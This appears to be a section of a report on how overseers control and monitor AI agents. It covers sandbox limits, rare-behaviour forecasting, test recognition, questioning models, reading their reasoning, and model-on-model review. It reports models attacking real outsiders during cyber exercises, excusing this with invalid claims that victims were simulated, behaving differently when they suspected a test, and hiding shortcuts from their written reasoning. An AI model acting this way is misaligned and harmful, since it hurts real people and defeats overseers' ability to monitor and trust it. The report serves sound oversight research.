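An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the incidents, because it missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. A review also can't prevent damage an agent has already done.

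### Limiting what the agent can do

An overseer doesn't need to predict which action an agent will choose if every action available to it is acceptable. For example, a company could give its coding agent a copy of the project on a computer with no network connection. The agent might ruin the copy, but it couldn't damage the original or contact anyone. The designer of a successor also needs a claim that covers every action, but the overseer proves it from the agent's surroundings instead of its reasoning.

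The limits have to work in practice. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that models had acted against real people and organizations during cybersecurity tests in which it had deliberately left internet access on. Leaving access on was its standard practice at the time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), but the institute has since changed it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

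Strict limits also make an agent less useful. A coding agent without a network connection can't download a library it needs or send a customer the finished program. An overseer who allows these actions has to consider how they could be combined. Ten permitted commands can form 10^50 different sequences of 50 commands, and a rule that checks each command separately may miss a harmful sequence.

Greater capability can weaken a limit with a gap in it, because an agent that tries more strategies is more likely to find the gap. It is more likely to find a flaw in a grader for the same reason. The overseer has to find the gap before the agent does, but doesn't have to predict which action the agent will choose. In a rich domain, nobody can be sure of listing every gap.

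### Estimating rare behavior from small samples

An overseer who has to leave an agent some freedom needs to predict how it will behave, usually from tests run before release. But developers can test a model on only a tiny share of the situations it will meet in use. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 tests without a failure, that limit is 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses.

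Anthropic's *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to learn more from the same number of tests. For each test prompt, the researchers estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behavior. This probability can be far too small for the behavior to appear in a single answer. The highest probabilities grow in a regular way as prompts are added, so the researchers can fit a curve to them and extend it to a much larger number of prompts.

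As a simplified example, suppose the highest elicitation probability is one in a million among 10 prompts, one in 100,000 among 100, and one in 10,000 among 1,000. The developer would probably never see the behavior by sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts. But if the highest probability keeps rising tenfold with every tenfold increase in prompts, then one prompt in a set of a million should produce the behavior about 10% of the time. In the paper's experiments, such forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as the researchers had tested. An earlier method, by Wu and Hilton (2024), predicted only how likely a model was to produce one specific token on artificial prompts.

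These forecasts apply only if the tested prompts resemble those the model will later receive. The cybersecurity incidents show how much the situation matters. Anthropic's first search found about one incident per 47,000 transcripts in which Claude could have reached the internet. The wider search of 481 million transcripts, which included many other kinds of task, found fewer than one per 100 million. But in the UK institute's tests, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs. The searches and tests covered different models and used different criteria, so their rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, a forecast for Mythos 5 in the UK tests based on the lowest rate would have been too low by a factor of more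 than ten million.

A finding of no misconduct also applies only to the conduct the researchers tested for. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for sabotage of research and found no confirmed case. An overseer can't infer from this whether the same models would go beyond their instructions in a cybersecurity exercise.

### Models that recognize tests

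A test is a good guide to a model's behavior only if the model would behave the same way outside it. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each with a permitted target. They recorded how often a model tried to attack an outsider, and what reasons appeared in its written reasoning when it didn't.

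| Model | Runs with an attempted attack on an outsider | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
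| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra went beyond its instructions more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The rate of attempted attacks rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for Astra. The institute tested Astra before its release, so the overseers had this warning in time. Järviniemi and his co-authors suggest that practical barriers may partly explain such increases with capability. Opus 5.5 didn't attempt an attack either, but the same forecast doesn't follow for both models. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked impractical, so it might attack if the barriers were lower or if it became better at overcoming them.

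Recognizing a test can make a model look either better or worse than it is. If a model reasons as though the victims are simulated, it may do things it wouldn't do to real people. If it reasons as though the exercise is a test of its alignment, it may hold back. The newer Anthropic models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also mentioned a possible alignment test in their reasoning much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. The investigators therefore can't tell how much of the drop in attacks from 60% to almost zero came from better alignment.

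In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, its reasoning included the correct statement that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Astra's attacks still broke the instructions of the simulated exercise, but the 32% rate may not apply to exercises with real internet access.

It would also be a mistake to ignore bad behavior because a model described its surroundings as simulated. In the real incidents, models made such statements about real people. OpenAI has found such statements in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the models were doing real work. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

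### Asking the model

An overseer could also ask a model for its view of an action. In another set of experiments, the investigators compared what models said with what they did at the same point in the same task. They started with a summary of Mythos 5's work just before it acted against an outsider in the July incident, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the outsider was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. They then either let a model continue the task with simulated tools or asked it directly about the outsider and the limits of the exercise.

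With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside the exercise. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to three of 25 runs. The direct instruction therefore changed its behavior far more than information it could describe correctly.

All seven models in the main comparison consistently answered that the attack would cause real harm. Six of them frequently continued the attack in the same situations, while Opus 5.5 never attacked. An overseer therefore couldn't use the answer to tell which models would attack.

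The gap between answers and conduct varied with the wording of the question. When the models were asked only whether the person was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The researchers also didn't ask the models to predict their own next action, and a model can correctly call an action harmful and then take it without having made a wrong prediction. The experiments show that a model's stated judgment is a poor guide to its conduct, but asking it directly what it will do next might work better or worse.

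Answers can also change during a task. When Mythos 5 was questioned after every step, it said more and more often that the person was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. Its justifications were often plainly invalid. In 12% of its answers about whether the person was real, for instance, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the surroundings were artificial, even though it was a 2026 model. All 15 kinds of invalid justification found in the models' answers supported the conclusion that the person was simulated.

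These errors were consistent, so an overseer who knew about them could correct for them. If a model's mistakes about who is real always favor continuing the task, its claim that a person is simulated deserves less weight than its claim that a person is real. The investigators suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they had no detailed information about the training.

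### Reading the model's reasoning

Written reasoning gives an overseer more information than the answer to a single question, because the model produces it while doing the task. Järviniemi and his co-authors consider it crucial to understanding the July incident. But a model can act without first writing down the most important fact. In runs where a model continued the attack, its reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems between 11% and 57% of the time, depending on the model. A monitor that searched only for such mentions would have missed many of the attacks.

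Reasoning that justifies an action can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents, because the model's invalid reasoning made the conduct look acceptable.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa of Google describe a small training run, which didn't produce a released model, where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

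Someone who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. Suppose the model had taken 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If the total rose by 26%, it would have taken 126 at the end and mentioned only about 80, so the number of unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, but the evidence comes from a single small run.

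Overseers may not know how far a model can control what it writes. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, but nobody knew when it came out because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist yet. A model with this ability may not use it to hide anything, but an overseer has less reason to conclude that nothing is wrong when the model's reasoning shows no evidence of a problem.

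### Using one model to check another

People can't read millions of transcripts, so overseers increasingly give the job to other models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined how this depends on the similarity between models. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers adjusted for this:

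$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}$$

Expected agreement is how often the models would give the same answer if they had their actual accuracies but made their mistakes independently. A κ of 0 means they agree only as often as expected, and a κ of 1 means they always agree.

Goel and his co-authors found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. This makes it easier for one model to predict another's answers, but harder for it to catch the other's mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of four-option questions correctly. The table compares independent mistakes with a case where the second model shares 60% of the first model's mistakes and chooses the same wrong option each time.

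| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| How often the second model's answer predicts the first's | 81% | 92% |
| Share of the first model's mistakes on which the second is right | 90% | 40% |
| κ | 0 | 0.57 |

The second model is equally accurate in both cases, so an overseer who knew only its accuracy couldn't tell how many mistakes it would catch. The overseer should choose a similar model, ideally a copy, to forecast what an agent will do. But a model that fails on different questions is more useful for finding the agent's mistakes, even if it is somewhat less accurate overall.

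Goel and his co-authors also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Their evidence on shared mistakes comes from multiple-choice questions, and models may differ more in long tasks where they choose their own methods. The concern still applies to some of the evidence about the 2026 incidents. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's search, and Opus 5 ran the UK institute's simulated exercises and classified the results, including its own. If Claude models tend to accept the same bad justifications, a Claude reviewer may accept them too.
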